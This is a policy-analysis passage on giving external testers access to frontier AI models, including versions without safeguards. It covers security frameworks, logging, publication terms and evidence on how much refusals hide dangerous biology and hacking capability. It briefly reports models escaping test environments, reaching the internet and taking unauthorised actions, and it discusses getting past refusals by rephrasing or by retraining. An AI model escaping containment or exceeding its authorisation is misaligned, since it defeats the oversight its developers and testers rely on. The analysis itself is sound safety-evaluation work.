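Developers can partly address this by having outside testers work inside the company. In November, OpenAI named four organisations that would do so: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can use source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, depending on what each project needs. This lets them look for failures that OpenAI hasn't thought of, while the models stay on its machines. But the first projects examine whether models act against their developers' intentions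 and whether OpenAI would notice, not how much a model without safeguards could help someone make a weapon.

OpenAI was under pressure when it announced this. California sued the company that same week, alleging that its internal culture "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". No court has ruled on the claim yet.

### Anthropic's pause in the summer of 2026

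On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic began a review of its own test runs that eventually covered 141,006 of them. That day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet and stopped all cyber evaluations. It resumed internal evaluations soon afterward and external ones by 31 August, so the external pause lasted at most about five and a half weeks.

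Anthropic gave containment as its reason, explaining that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, when it needed several. Before restarting, it asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to security practices including live monitoring and, by default, no internet access.

In its July post, Anthropic said that partners offer a wider range of test environments than it could build alone, as well as an independent assessment. It did not argue that outsiders should go without such models. The models in the three incidents weren't helpful-only, because they still had their safety training even though their classifiers were off. Anthropic closed access until it could make testing safer, so the pause gives little support to keeping outsiders away permanently.

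### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

The next restriction was harder to explain. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations on 1 September. ITPro, citing the Financial Times, reports that comparable American bodies had access but UK AISI did not, and that Anthropic had never before left the institute out of pre-release testing.

Anthropic did not at first explain why it had excluded a UK government institute from testing Mythos 5.1. It later gave a statement, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", but did not say why. Anthropic says it limits Mythos 5.1 to vetted users because others could misuse its abilities in cybersecurity and biology, as Ticong notes in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). But this doesn't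 explain why it excluded the institute, which had tested Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off only weeks before. Ticong also points out that the institute had just published an account of unauthorised actions by Mythos 5, though she does not claim that this was why it lost access. British officials interpreted the exclusion as part of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but Anthropic has not given a commercial reason.

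Another possible explanation appeared on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from UK AISI until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior US official who said that the companies were American and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". According to Mint, the official also said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic didn't immediately reply. OpenAI declined to comment, so it gave no public reason of its own, and it is unclear whether it held anything back.

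By October, LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* and Butcher both stated as fact that the White House's intervention led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. This is plausible, particularly since the government had temporarily barred foreign users from Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, but Anthropic has not said so itself. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it in early September, so either US authorities had finished with Astra in time or the policy was looser than the official suggested.

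### Access at another government's discretion

The White House soon withdrew the request, the Telegraph reported on 11 October. The next day, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that UK AISI would keep its early access. He was "very confident" that it could test the latest models, according to *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic immediately answered Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*.

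On 1 December, the institute again announced results from OpenAI models without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the institute plans further tests with other companies' models. It remains unclear whether Anthropic has given the institute Mythos 5.1.

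A government has a reasonable argument for protecting its own systems first. It may need time to fix weaknesses that a new model can exploit, and every foreign tester is one more organisation that could suffer a breach. If the home government finishes early enough, its allies can still test the model before launch, and the delay does them little harm.

Allies that can't test a model before launch lose the period in which their findings are most useful. Ticong notes that a later review can still uncover problems, but the developer can no longer fix its safeguards before the launch. The developer also loses help with security. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that British and American government testers had "materially improved the security of our systems". UK AISI is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg, so excluding it removes a good deal of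 the world's testing capacity.

Britain would also have to rely on American findings to judge risks to its own hospitals, banks and government networks, and it couldn't ask for tests of the threats that worried it most. Narayan did not present the October agreement as a permanent solution. He told Bloomberg that countries that depend on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Luna had already been out for two days when the White House's request became public in September.

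## The case for access under graded security conditions

A developer can grant access to helpful-only models case by case, only when testers can't answer their question any other way and their security is good enough for that particular model. OpenAI already limits helpful-only models to evaluations that need them, and says such access requires "strict security measures". The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, similarly says in its 2025 report on third-party assessments that testers should show they can handle privileged access before they get it, and should receive only the minimum information necessary.

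The position is hard to object to in this form. Most of the disagreement is about who decides what a test needs and how much the security conditions weaken the test.

### When a test needs the variant

The Forum's report gives a rough guide to the access each kind of tester needs. People who attack a model's safeguards need those safeguards in place, and reviewers who check a developer's reasoning may need only documents. For testers who measure underlying capabilities with their own methods, a version with limited safety training "may potentially be helpful". This wording is cautious, and it comes from an association whose members decide who gets access. A capability test can hardly do without such a version in subjects where the released model refuses most of the questions.

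A developer can also remove only the safeguards that would interfere with a given test. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking skills with the cyber classifiers off, and a team doing that work doesn't need a model that will also explain nerve agents. Classifiers are easy to turn off selectively, but removing refusals one field at a time would probably require training a separate variant for each field.

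A developer that wants to match security to a model's danger has to set the conditions before testing shows how dangerous the model is, but it may already have some of the information it needs. Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), companies that sign run quick, often automated evaluations at set points during development. They also estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. A developer could use both to choose a provisional security level. Because quick evaluations produce false negatives, it would be safer to start with at least the conditions the previous model needed and relax them only after the full tests.

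### Seven risks and a matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has made a detailed attempt to work out what could go wrong. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including people from frontier AI companies and testing organisations. They describe seven categories of security risk, and they treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others. They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each risk. These are their ratings for querying, in which a tester sends requests and reads what comes back:

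| Risk | What happens | Rating for querying |
|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the developer's methods to build a similar model | Low |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself, for example by planting a hidden trigger | Not applicable |
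| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material gets out by mistake | Low |
| Credential compromise | Someone uses a tester's stolen login | Medium |
| Access persistence | A tester's access still works after the agreed period, and someone exploits it | Medium |
| Weaponisation (an outcome) | Someone uses the model's abilities to cause harm | Medium |

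A rating of "high" means the access is a primary route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps noticeably, and "low" means it contributes little or only indirectly. The ratings measure how useful the access is to an attacker, not how much damage the attack could do. Querying is rated "high" for jailbreaks because people jailbreak a model by sending it requests. It is rated "medium" for theft because someone could send a very large number of requests and train a copy of the model on the answers (distillation).

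Hurel and colleagues conclude that querying is among the least risky types of access overall. The riskiest is permission to change the model's internal workings, which they rate "high" for manipulation, jailbreaks, persistence and weaponisation.

The framework has large gaps. It covers testing companies and independent researchers but leaves out government testers, although UK AISI and its American counterpart are the best-documented recipients of models without safeguards. It also omits open-weight models, and its table of recommended controls has no entry for manipulation. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world examples did not involve third-party testing, though one is the 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model, which the company had distributed to approved researchers.

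Google supported the project, and as a developer it has an interest in how strict the conditions are, but the recommendations don't obviously favour developers. In the table, the developer is responsible for every technical control, most of the procedural and contractual controls are shared, and no control is the tester's responsibility alone.

### Technical depth and misuse

RUSI's framework borrows its scale of access from Charnock and colleagues, who proposed three levels:

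| Level | What the tester can do with the model | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Query it before release, including helpful-only versions; read its chain of thought; switch classifiers on and off | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune it, change how it selects words, and see how probable it considered each one | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in capability |
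| AL3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and test the classifiers separately | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

Testers also get more information at the higher levels. At AL1 they learn which dangerous topics the developer included in the training data, and at AL3 they get a detailed breakdown of its contents. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without significant security risk. They know of no outside tester who has tried AL3 methods on a closed model.

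AL1 is "black-box" access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Higher levels let the tester see or alter more of the model's inner workings. The levels track the risk to the developer's trade secrets fairly well, since a tester who sees word probabilities can work out some details of the model's design. But they are a poor guide to the risk of misuse. Someone who wants help with a virus would gain almost nothing from using AL2 access to see how probable each word of a refusal was, but could gain a great deal from a helpful-only model, which is available at AL1.

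Charnock and colleagues present the levels as a way to describe access. Using them to decide how much security a tester needs would be a problem, because a helpful-only model would then come with the lightest conditions.

RUSI's matrix has no row for helpful-only models. The nearest entry is "safety control modification", which is part of the permission to change a model's internals. A tester given a finished helpful-only model can't change anything, so the manipulation rating for that row doesn't apply. But the tester can get the same answers as someone who had removed the safeguards, and the weaponisation rating for that row is "high", compared with "medium" for querying. A reasonable rating for a helpful-only model would start from the querying row and raise weaponisation to "high". The jailbreak rating would mean little, since there would be little left to bypass.

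Hurel and colleagues warn that access that looks low-risk can lead to more serious exploitation. A graded scheme could account for this by scoring access separately for technical depth and for what the model will do for the user, then setting the security conditions by the higher score.

### What the controls cost a test

Hosted access mainly reduces the risk that the weights will be stolen. It does not stop a tester from copying down a dangerous answer, and it makes distillation harder only if the developer limits the number of requests. Testers must also trust the developer's word about what they are testing. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out that a developer could show testers one version and sell another. They suggest giving every version an arbitrary identification number, which would reveal nothing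 about its design. Testers also lose the ability to look inside the model, although Charnock and colleagues note that developers can offer some of the deeper tools through an API without releasing the weights.

Named accounts that expire automatically deal with stolen logins and with access that outlasts the project. Hurel and colleagues add hardware security keys and a check for dormant accounts. These measures are cheap and barely affect a test while it is running, but account expiry can make the test hard to repeat. If another scientist questions a result six months later, the tester may need to run the same version again after the account has expired. Charnock and colleagues consider lasting access to the same version important for repeating evaluations. A developer could store the old version and reopen the account on request, but it would then have to keep a helpful-only model that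 it might prefer to delete.

Staff vetting reduces the chance that a tester deliberately misuses the model, which neither hosted access nor expiring accounts can prevent, but it is a weaker defence against carelessness. It shrinks the pool of qualified testers too. According to the Frontier Model Forum, few experts know both how to get the most out of a model and how a field such as biosecurity works, and some of them would fail a security check, or decline one, for reasons unrelated to the test. Vetting also takes time that a tester with three working days before a launch doesn't have, so an organisation has to vet its people before it knows which model they will test.

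A classified room, or a supervised one at the developer's offices, protects against outside attackers and helps keep secret material from leaving, though an agent's own network connections need separate controls wherever the testers sit. The American agreements of May 2026 allow classified testing. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". That now looks too pessimistic, because METR has spent three weeks inside Anthropic, and OpenAI has agreed to similar work with four organisations. Testing in such rooms still suits only a few people at a time. A biologist without clearance can't join a classified test, and a team that needs live web searches or a large computing cluster may not have them in the room. The findings may also become classified, and then other scientists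 can't check them.

Testers' records still need protection after their access to the model ends. A developer can close an account within minutes, but the tester will still have the transcripts, which may contain working instructions for a weapon. Hurel and colleagues recommend rules for storing, moving and retaining transcripts, contracts that require testers to destroy data, and a deadline in hours for telling the developer about a newly discovered dangerous capability. These rules reduce the risk of accidental exposure and weaponisation, but destroying data can also remove the evidence needed to check a tester's findings. If a tester reports that a model gave 56 dangerous answers and has since destroyed them, nobody can check whether the answers would have worked. Keeping the originals in one secure archive and letting a second vetted expert grade a sample would allow some checking while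 preserving most of the protection.

### Logging and secret questions

Logging gives a developer a record of what testers asked, when they asked it and from which account. Hurel and colleagues recommend it as a defence against theft. With a helpful-only model, which lacks the safeguards that would normally stop a dangerous request, the log may also be the developer's only way of noticing one.

Testers have good reasons to object, and Bucknall and colleagues list several. If the developer stores test questions, they may end up in the training data of a later model, which would then do well on the test without being more capable in general. A developer that knows how a tester scores the answers can also tune its model to the score. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen, which programmed its cars to detect the official emissions test and run differently during it. A government's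 questions about weapons or cyberattacks may be dangerous in themselves, or reveal what the government knows.

Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict with sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private and R the information that it requires from the other, where "information" includes access to a model and assurances about behaviour. A mutual privacy problem exists when both of these overlaps contain something:

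- P(developer) ∩ R(tester) ≠ ∅
- P(tester) ∩ R(developer) ≠ ∅

A test of a helpful-only model can easily meet both conditions. The tester needs a model that the developer would rather keep to itself. The tester also wants to hide its questions, but the developer needs some assurance that the tester is staying within the agreed limits, which is hard to get without seeing them.

With zero-data retention, OpenAI promises not to keep the tester's data, but this also removes records that could reveal misuse. The tester still has to trust that promise. The questions pass through OpenAI's computers, and Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an outsider could verify that nobody recorded them. Some testers therefore hold back their best material. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 model only on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept the fully private set away from the company's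 servers. A government that did the same with its most sensitive questions would lose much of the benefit of having its own testers.

As a compromise, the developer could keep a partial log, deleting the text but retaining the account name, the time and the number of requests. This would work reasonably well against distillation, which takes an enormous number of requests. It would do little against a thief who wants one recipe, because 20 extra requests would not stand out if the tester normally sends 5,000 a day. A login from an unfamiliar place might expose the thief, but a vetted employee with bad intentions would leave no such sign.

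The tester could also keep the full record locked and open it to an agreed inspector after an incident, but then the organisation under suspicion would be holding the evidence. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know, though developers would have to give up some control and both sides would have to trust the intermediary. Technical solutions are further off. Bucknall and colleagues knew of no cryptographic method for proving that a company isn't logging requests. Secure enclaves, sealed areas of a computer chip, have worked in a demonstration, but only for standard question sets, and the tester could see the model's architecture.

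For now, the best arrangement probably depends on how sensitive the questions are. A private company that asks about published biology loses little by accepting full logging, as long as the developer doesn't train on the questions. A government institute with secret questions needs zero retention, so the developer has to rely more on vetting and on the institute's supervision of its staff.

### Permission to publish

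The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published seem to come from at least two agreements. One set of terms lets "suppliers" use their work for research and academic publication if the use isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential, and has OpenAI's written approval beforehand. The restriction on results from a non-public version may end when that version goes on sale, which would help testers of ordinary pre-release models but not testers of helpful-only ones.

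The other terms are looser. Researchers can publish non-commercial findings from the public version without approval. They need approval for other versions, but the duty of confidentiality ends after two years unless the information is a trade secret. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra in about 13 months, so a warning about a helpful-only model, if held back for two years, could come out after the model had been replaced.

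The supplier terms also make the agreement itself confidential, so a tester may be unable to tell readers what the developer allowed. This could be one reason public accounts so often leave out which version of the model a tester had.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it names reports by METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Irregular that came out after such a review. These reports show that testers can get approval, but not how often OpenAI has refused it or how much testers left out in advance. Some review is reasonable when a report may contain dangerous instructions, but the excerpts don't limit OpenAI to removing those instructions or set a deadline for its answer. A contract that did both would reduce the same risk while restricting the tester's independence much less. It is unclear whether governments accept similar terms, since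 OpenAI describes its work with the British and American institutes separately.

### What the European code requires

Outside testing mostly depends on voluntary agreements, and a developer that dislikes a tester's terms can walk away, as Bucknall and colleagues note. The European Union's code of practice gives testers somewhat more leverage. Its chairs call the code voluntary in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website. The European Commission says the safety chapter matters only to the few companies with the most advanced models, but those companies have duties under the AI Act whether or not they sign.

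Companies that sign must complete a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and they report to the EU's AI Office on what they have done. They also promise outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources" (quoted in Hurel and colleagues).

Charnock and colleagues trace the duty to share less protected models to Measure 3.5, which also covers the chain of thought. The measure concerns monitoring after release, but they infer that evaluators should probably have the same access before release, because the security risks and costs are similar. A developer could reply that an unreleased model is more sensitive, because nobody has had time to fix the weaknesses it can exploit. The White House made much the same argument in September.

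The code recognises three standards of "appropriate" practice: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to their three levels. If they are right, a helpful-only model is part of the minimum. They accept that the code can be interpreted in other ways and that meeting one of the standards may not be enough to comply.

The code also supports grading in principle, because under it developers should scrutinise models in proportion to their risk. But under the graded approach, security conditions also become stricter as the risk rises, so fewer testers can meet them. The Frontier Model Forum already sees few organisations that can do rigorous and secure assessments.

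Strict security requirements could leave the most dangerous models with no outside testers. An online encyclopedia article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, describes two exemptions from the duty to use independent evaluators: one for a model that is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the code, and one for a company that can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. If "qualified" includes security, a developer could set requirements that no evaluator meets and then do all the testing itself.

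Someone other than the developer could decide which testers are secure enough. Tlaie and Farrell propose that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, accredit testers. The developer would then have to accept an accredited tester's security and could dispute only whether the test needed the variant without safeguards. Accreditation would work best if other countries recognised it, and the White House's September request to withhold models from UK AISI suggests that this would take some negotiation.

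## How much capability safeguards hide from a tester

The argument for helpful-only access depends on the claim that safeguards hide dangerous capabilities from testers. Measuring how much they hide requires scoring the same model on the same test with and without safeguards. Few such pairs of scores are public for closed models, so much of the evidence comes from open-weight models or from tests that removed only some of the safeguards.

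### The published pairs

In early 2025, researchers at FAR.AI, a non-profit that studies AI safety, found that companies rarely tested a model both with and without safeguards (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*). OpenAI did best, because its system card for o1 compared detailed scores from before and after mitigation on tasks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google had tested Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards. Anthropic had tested a "low-refusal" version of Claude 3 and 3.5, but it was unclear how often that version still refused, and Anthropic did not report the ordinary version's scores. Meta described some of its hacking tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing. Outside testers mostly had models with the safeguards on.

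Access has improved since then, but OpenAI gives no scores in its account of the GPT-5 tests that outsiders ran with and without mitigations. SecureBio's two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol provide the right comparison. Anthropic's influence-campaign test on Opus 5 also provides a rough comparison, and in that test the refusals hid very little capability.

With so few paired comparisons, supporters of access can show that refusals distort test results, but not how large the error usually is. Nor can supporters of restriction show that the error is small. The developers hold most of the data needed to measure it.

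### What a refusal rate reveals

Even without a pair, a tester can work out how far refusals could have distorted a score. Suppose a model refuses a share *r* of the questions and gets a share *a* of the others right. If it had answered everything, its score would have been between these two values:

- (1 − *r*)*a*, if it would have got every refused question wrong
- (1 − *r*)*a* + *r*, if it would have got every refused question right

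Refusals can lower a model's score by at most *r*, the share of the test it refuses. That is at most five percentage points if the model refuses 5% of the test, but it could be as many as 90 if the model refuses 90%.

SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported its refusal rates. OpenAI had switched off its biology filter for these tests, but the model could still refuse.

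| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.5's score | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 questions on practical virology | 52.0% | None |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Standard laboratory methods | 56.2% | None |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work on especially worrying pathogens | 64.7% | 0.1% |
| World Class Biology | 96 questions on very rare expert knowledge | 53.2% | 4.9% |

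Outright refusals hid almost no capability here. GPT-5.5 scored higher than every expert who had taken the virology test. Expert virologists average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, even with internet access, according to *AIs Are Expert-Level at Many Virology Skills*.

Other models refused far more of the same questions. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the Human Pathogen test and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, but both did better than GPT-5.5 on the questions they answered. Opus 4 therefore scores less than 10% if refusals count as wrong answers, but beats GPT-5.5 if they are excluded. Neither result is a reliable measure of its capability, because the few questions it answered may have been the easiest.

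GPT-5.5 refused more often when SecureBio asked it to carry out work than when SecureBio asked it to answer questions. In one task, which involved getting DNA designs past suppliers' safety screening, it fully or partly refused 23% of the time. SecureBio also gave it nine tasks in which an agent uses specialised biology software to design proteins. On most of these, it refused so often that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining attempts.

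Scoring every refusal as zero can also mislead testers. In one of the protein tasks, GPT-5.5 made a refusal statement in every run but still scored points, because it then offered an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements.

The opposite error is harder to spot. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI method that trains a model to give a limited, safe answer where it would once have refused. Human reviewers found the answers at least as safe as those of a model trained to refuse, and more helpful. But a tester may mistake a withheld detail for a gap in the model's capability, and the answer won't count as a refusal. The true score of such a model could therefore be above the upper limit in the calculation.

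Three SecureBio scientists with doctorates spent about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. Even with the biology filter off, the models often discussed general concepts but withheld practical details, and SecureBio found it hard to establish the full extent of their knowledge in two of the scientists' specialist fields.

### How the gap changes with model size

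Researchers can test open-weight models in any condition they like. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, compared Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models before and after removing their refusals. They measured two things:

- Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a multiple-choice test of nearly 4,000 questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions are related to dangerous work but are mostly harmless in themselves.
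- Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model went along with, as judged by an automated grader. There were 283 such requests in biology, 312 in chemistry and 516 in hacking.

The researchers multiplied the two to estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is how much this figure rises when the safeguards are removed. The table gives the biology results for Llama models that they retrained to stop refusing, with the gap calculated from their published figures.

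| Model size (number of weights) | Accuracy before and after | Compliance before and after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.65 |

The gap about doubles from the smallest model to the largest. It dips at 70 billion parameters because that model complied with 18% of the dangerous requests even before retraining. After retraining, the smallest model scored 0.33 and the largest 0.68. About half of that increase came from the largest model's greater knowledge, since it would have scored 0.49 if it had complied only as often as the smallest. The rest came from larger models complying more often after retraining.

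In the Qwen family, the gap grew with model size mainly because the small models had few refusals to remove. As released, the smallest model complied with 74% of the dangerous biology requests and the largest with 21%.

With safeguards on, most of the Llama models looked about equally harmless, even though the larger ones contained far more knowledge. A tester who only sent dangerous requests would have missed this difference, which is a reason to give testers models without safeguards. But removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, so a tester could have measured the knowledge with them on.

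Dombrowski and colleagues checked which of the four options the model assigned the highest probability, a method that works even if the model would have refused to answer. To do this with a closed model, an outside tester would need to see those probabilities. Charnock and colleagues classify that access as AL2, one level above helpful-only access, so in this respect the substitute needs deeper technical access than the helpful-only model it replaces.

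The size of the gap is also uncertain. Multiplying accuracy by compliance assumes a model is as good at dangerous questions as at harmless ones, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be too high if it isn't. A model that complied with everything and guessed every answer would still score 0.25. The study also covers only two model families, both much weaker than the closed models of 2026, so the trend may not continue.

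### Biology, hacking and general agent work

In the Llama results, refusals seem to affect hacking tests about as much as biology tests, at least when the requests are openly criminal. As released, the largest model complied with 3% of the dangerous biology requests and 5% of the hacking requests. After retraining, it complied with 80% and 87%.

The fields differ more in what their capability tests look like. A hacking test is usually a practice challenge or an attack on a simulated network, which resembles the authorised work security professionals do every day. A test of whether a model can help with a dangerous virus is harder to present as innocent. Refusal training therefore probably hides less capability in hacking tests. It didn't stop the Claude models that broke into three real organisations in 2026, so it can't have been holding back much of their skill, though classifiers may hide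 more.

Refusals matter least in ordinary agent tasks, because most software work gives a model no reason to refuse. The main exception is AI research, since Anthropic's classifiers now react to work on building frontier AI. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models of late 2023 completed under 5% of software tasks that would take a person an hour, and those of mid-2025 completed over 40%. A poor harness can hide more of a model's capability on such tasks than refusals do. On SWE-bench, a public test of software engineering, the best harnesses available in late 2024 raised the average success rate by almost 40% over a minimal one.

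### The laboratory trial with novices

A model can score well on a biology test and still be of little use to a beginner in a laboratory, so researchers have to give it to beginners to learn whether it helps them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) describe their trial as the largest of this kind. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

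The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used materials that do not cause disease. Participants received goals, such as keeping a batch of cells alive through three rounds of growth, but no instructions. They had to pick the right supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. They calculated afterwards that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

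Other results suggest that the models helped a little. In the group with models, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the group without them (P = 0.059, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance). The group with models also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

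UK AISI found a much larger effect when people without a scientific background only had to write a plan. The odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. Following a protocol takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

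The trial's models had their safety classifiers off, but this alone doesn't make them helpful-only. The trial had no group using models with the classifiers on, so it can't show how much help the classifiers would have hidden. It measures how much the models helped beyond internet access alone, which appears to have been modest for novices in 2025. If so, safeguards could have hidden only a modest amount of practical help in this setting. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, since newer models and more skilled users could do better. In the group with models, 40% of participants never uploaded an image for a model to examine, although the work often involved judging things by eye.

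#### Why novice trials need so many people

Uplift trials measure what untrained people could do with a model, so they have to give models with reduced safeguards to the kind of people ordinary testing arrangements try to keep out. At the success rate seen in the internet group, researchers would also need about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate with the same kind of one-sided test. Adding a third group that uses the production model would let them measure what the safeguards hide, and would bring the total to about 750 people.

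No developer could vet 250 novices as thoroughly as a handful of specialists. Hong and colleagues recruited through universities, social media and community events. They limited the risk by allowing access only on the study's devices during supervised sessions, and by recording chats and web searches. A trial with a helpful-only model would depend much more on these controls, because the model wouldn't refuse questions about a real pathogen.

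Anthropic's trials, which use a few expert teams or groups of eight to ten, are far easier to supervise, but trials that small can reliably detect only very large effects.

### Whether removing refusals changes the model's skill

A helpful-only model's score reflects both the capability that refusals were hiding and anything else that changed when the developer made the variant. Bowen and colleagues say the version without mitigations should do at least as well as the ordinary one on tasks that neither refuses.

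The retrained Llama models gave worse answers to harmless questions. Dombrowski and colleagues asked them 100 trivia questions and had another AI model grade the quality of the answers. The 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 93% before retraining to 70% after, and the 405-billion-parameter model's fell from 97% to 92%. But the smaller model's score on multiple-choice biology questions stayed at 73%. A developer who used only multiple-choice questions to check a helpful-only model could easily miss a loss like this.

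Dombrowski and colleagues also used a method that required no retraining. It kept the Llama models' trivia scores within two points of the originals, though they couldn't apply it to the largest model. So removing refusals doesn't have to make a model worse. Leaving out refusal training from the start may also do less damage than undoing it. But testers need to see how the versions with and without safeguards compare, and Anthropic did not compare them directly for Mythos 5.

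Developers can also leave some refusals in place, as they did in the Mythos 5 snapshot, or add skills the model didn't have. The scores of OpenAI's worst-case versions of gpt-oss are useful for judging what an attacker could build, but they include skills that came from extra training, not just those that refusals had hidden.

A helpful-only version may differ from the released model in behaviour as well as skills. Dombrowski and colleagues cite research in which training a model on a narrow task caused it to misbehave much more broadly. A helpful-only version might also behave worse because of how it was made, so a tester who wants to know whether the released model would deceive its users should test the released model.

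A high score from a helpful-only model is fairly good evidence of danger, because retraining that only removes refusals is unlikely to teach a model virology. A low score is weaker evidence of safety, since the retraining may have damaged the model.

### What the substitutes recover

A developer that doesn't want to give out helpful-only models can offer testers other ways to measure capability.

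| Method | What it recovers | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the task to sound harmless | Some answers the model would otherwise refuse | Whatever it still refuses, and anything lost in the rephrasing |
| Use harmless proxy tasks | Most general knowledge and troubleshooting skill | Dangerous details, and the ability to combine them into a plan |
| Turn classifiers off and keep refusal training | Answers that only the filter blocked | Answers the model itself refuses or waters down |
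| Use a helpful-only model | Nearly everything, if the variant is sound | Skills that the retraining damaged |

SecureBio found that framing a request as harmless could sometimes weaken GPT-5.5's refusals. But a rephrased question may no longer test the same thing. If the tester takes out the name of a pathogen, the question can't test the model's knowledge of that pathogen. Rephrasing may also take more effort as safeguards improve. UK AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for some kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the better protected one.

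Proxy tasks work well for testing knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test leaves out openly hazardous material, and GPT-5.5 answered every question. But the tester has to assume that a model that can fix a harmless experiment could also fix a dangerous one. Many proxies have also become too easy to show which strong models are more dangerous. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports that models quickly reached near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of this kind, though not on the virology test.

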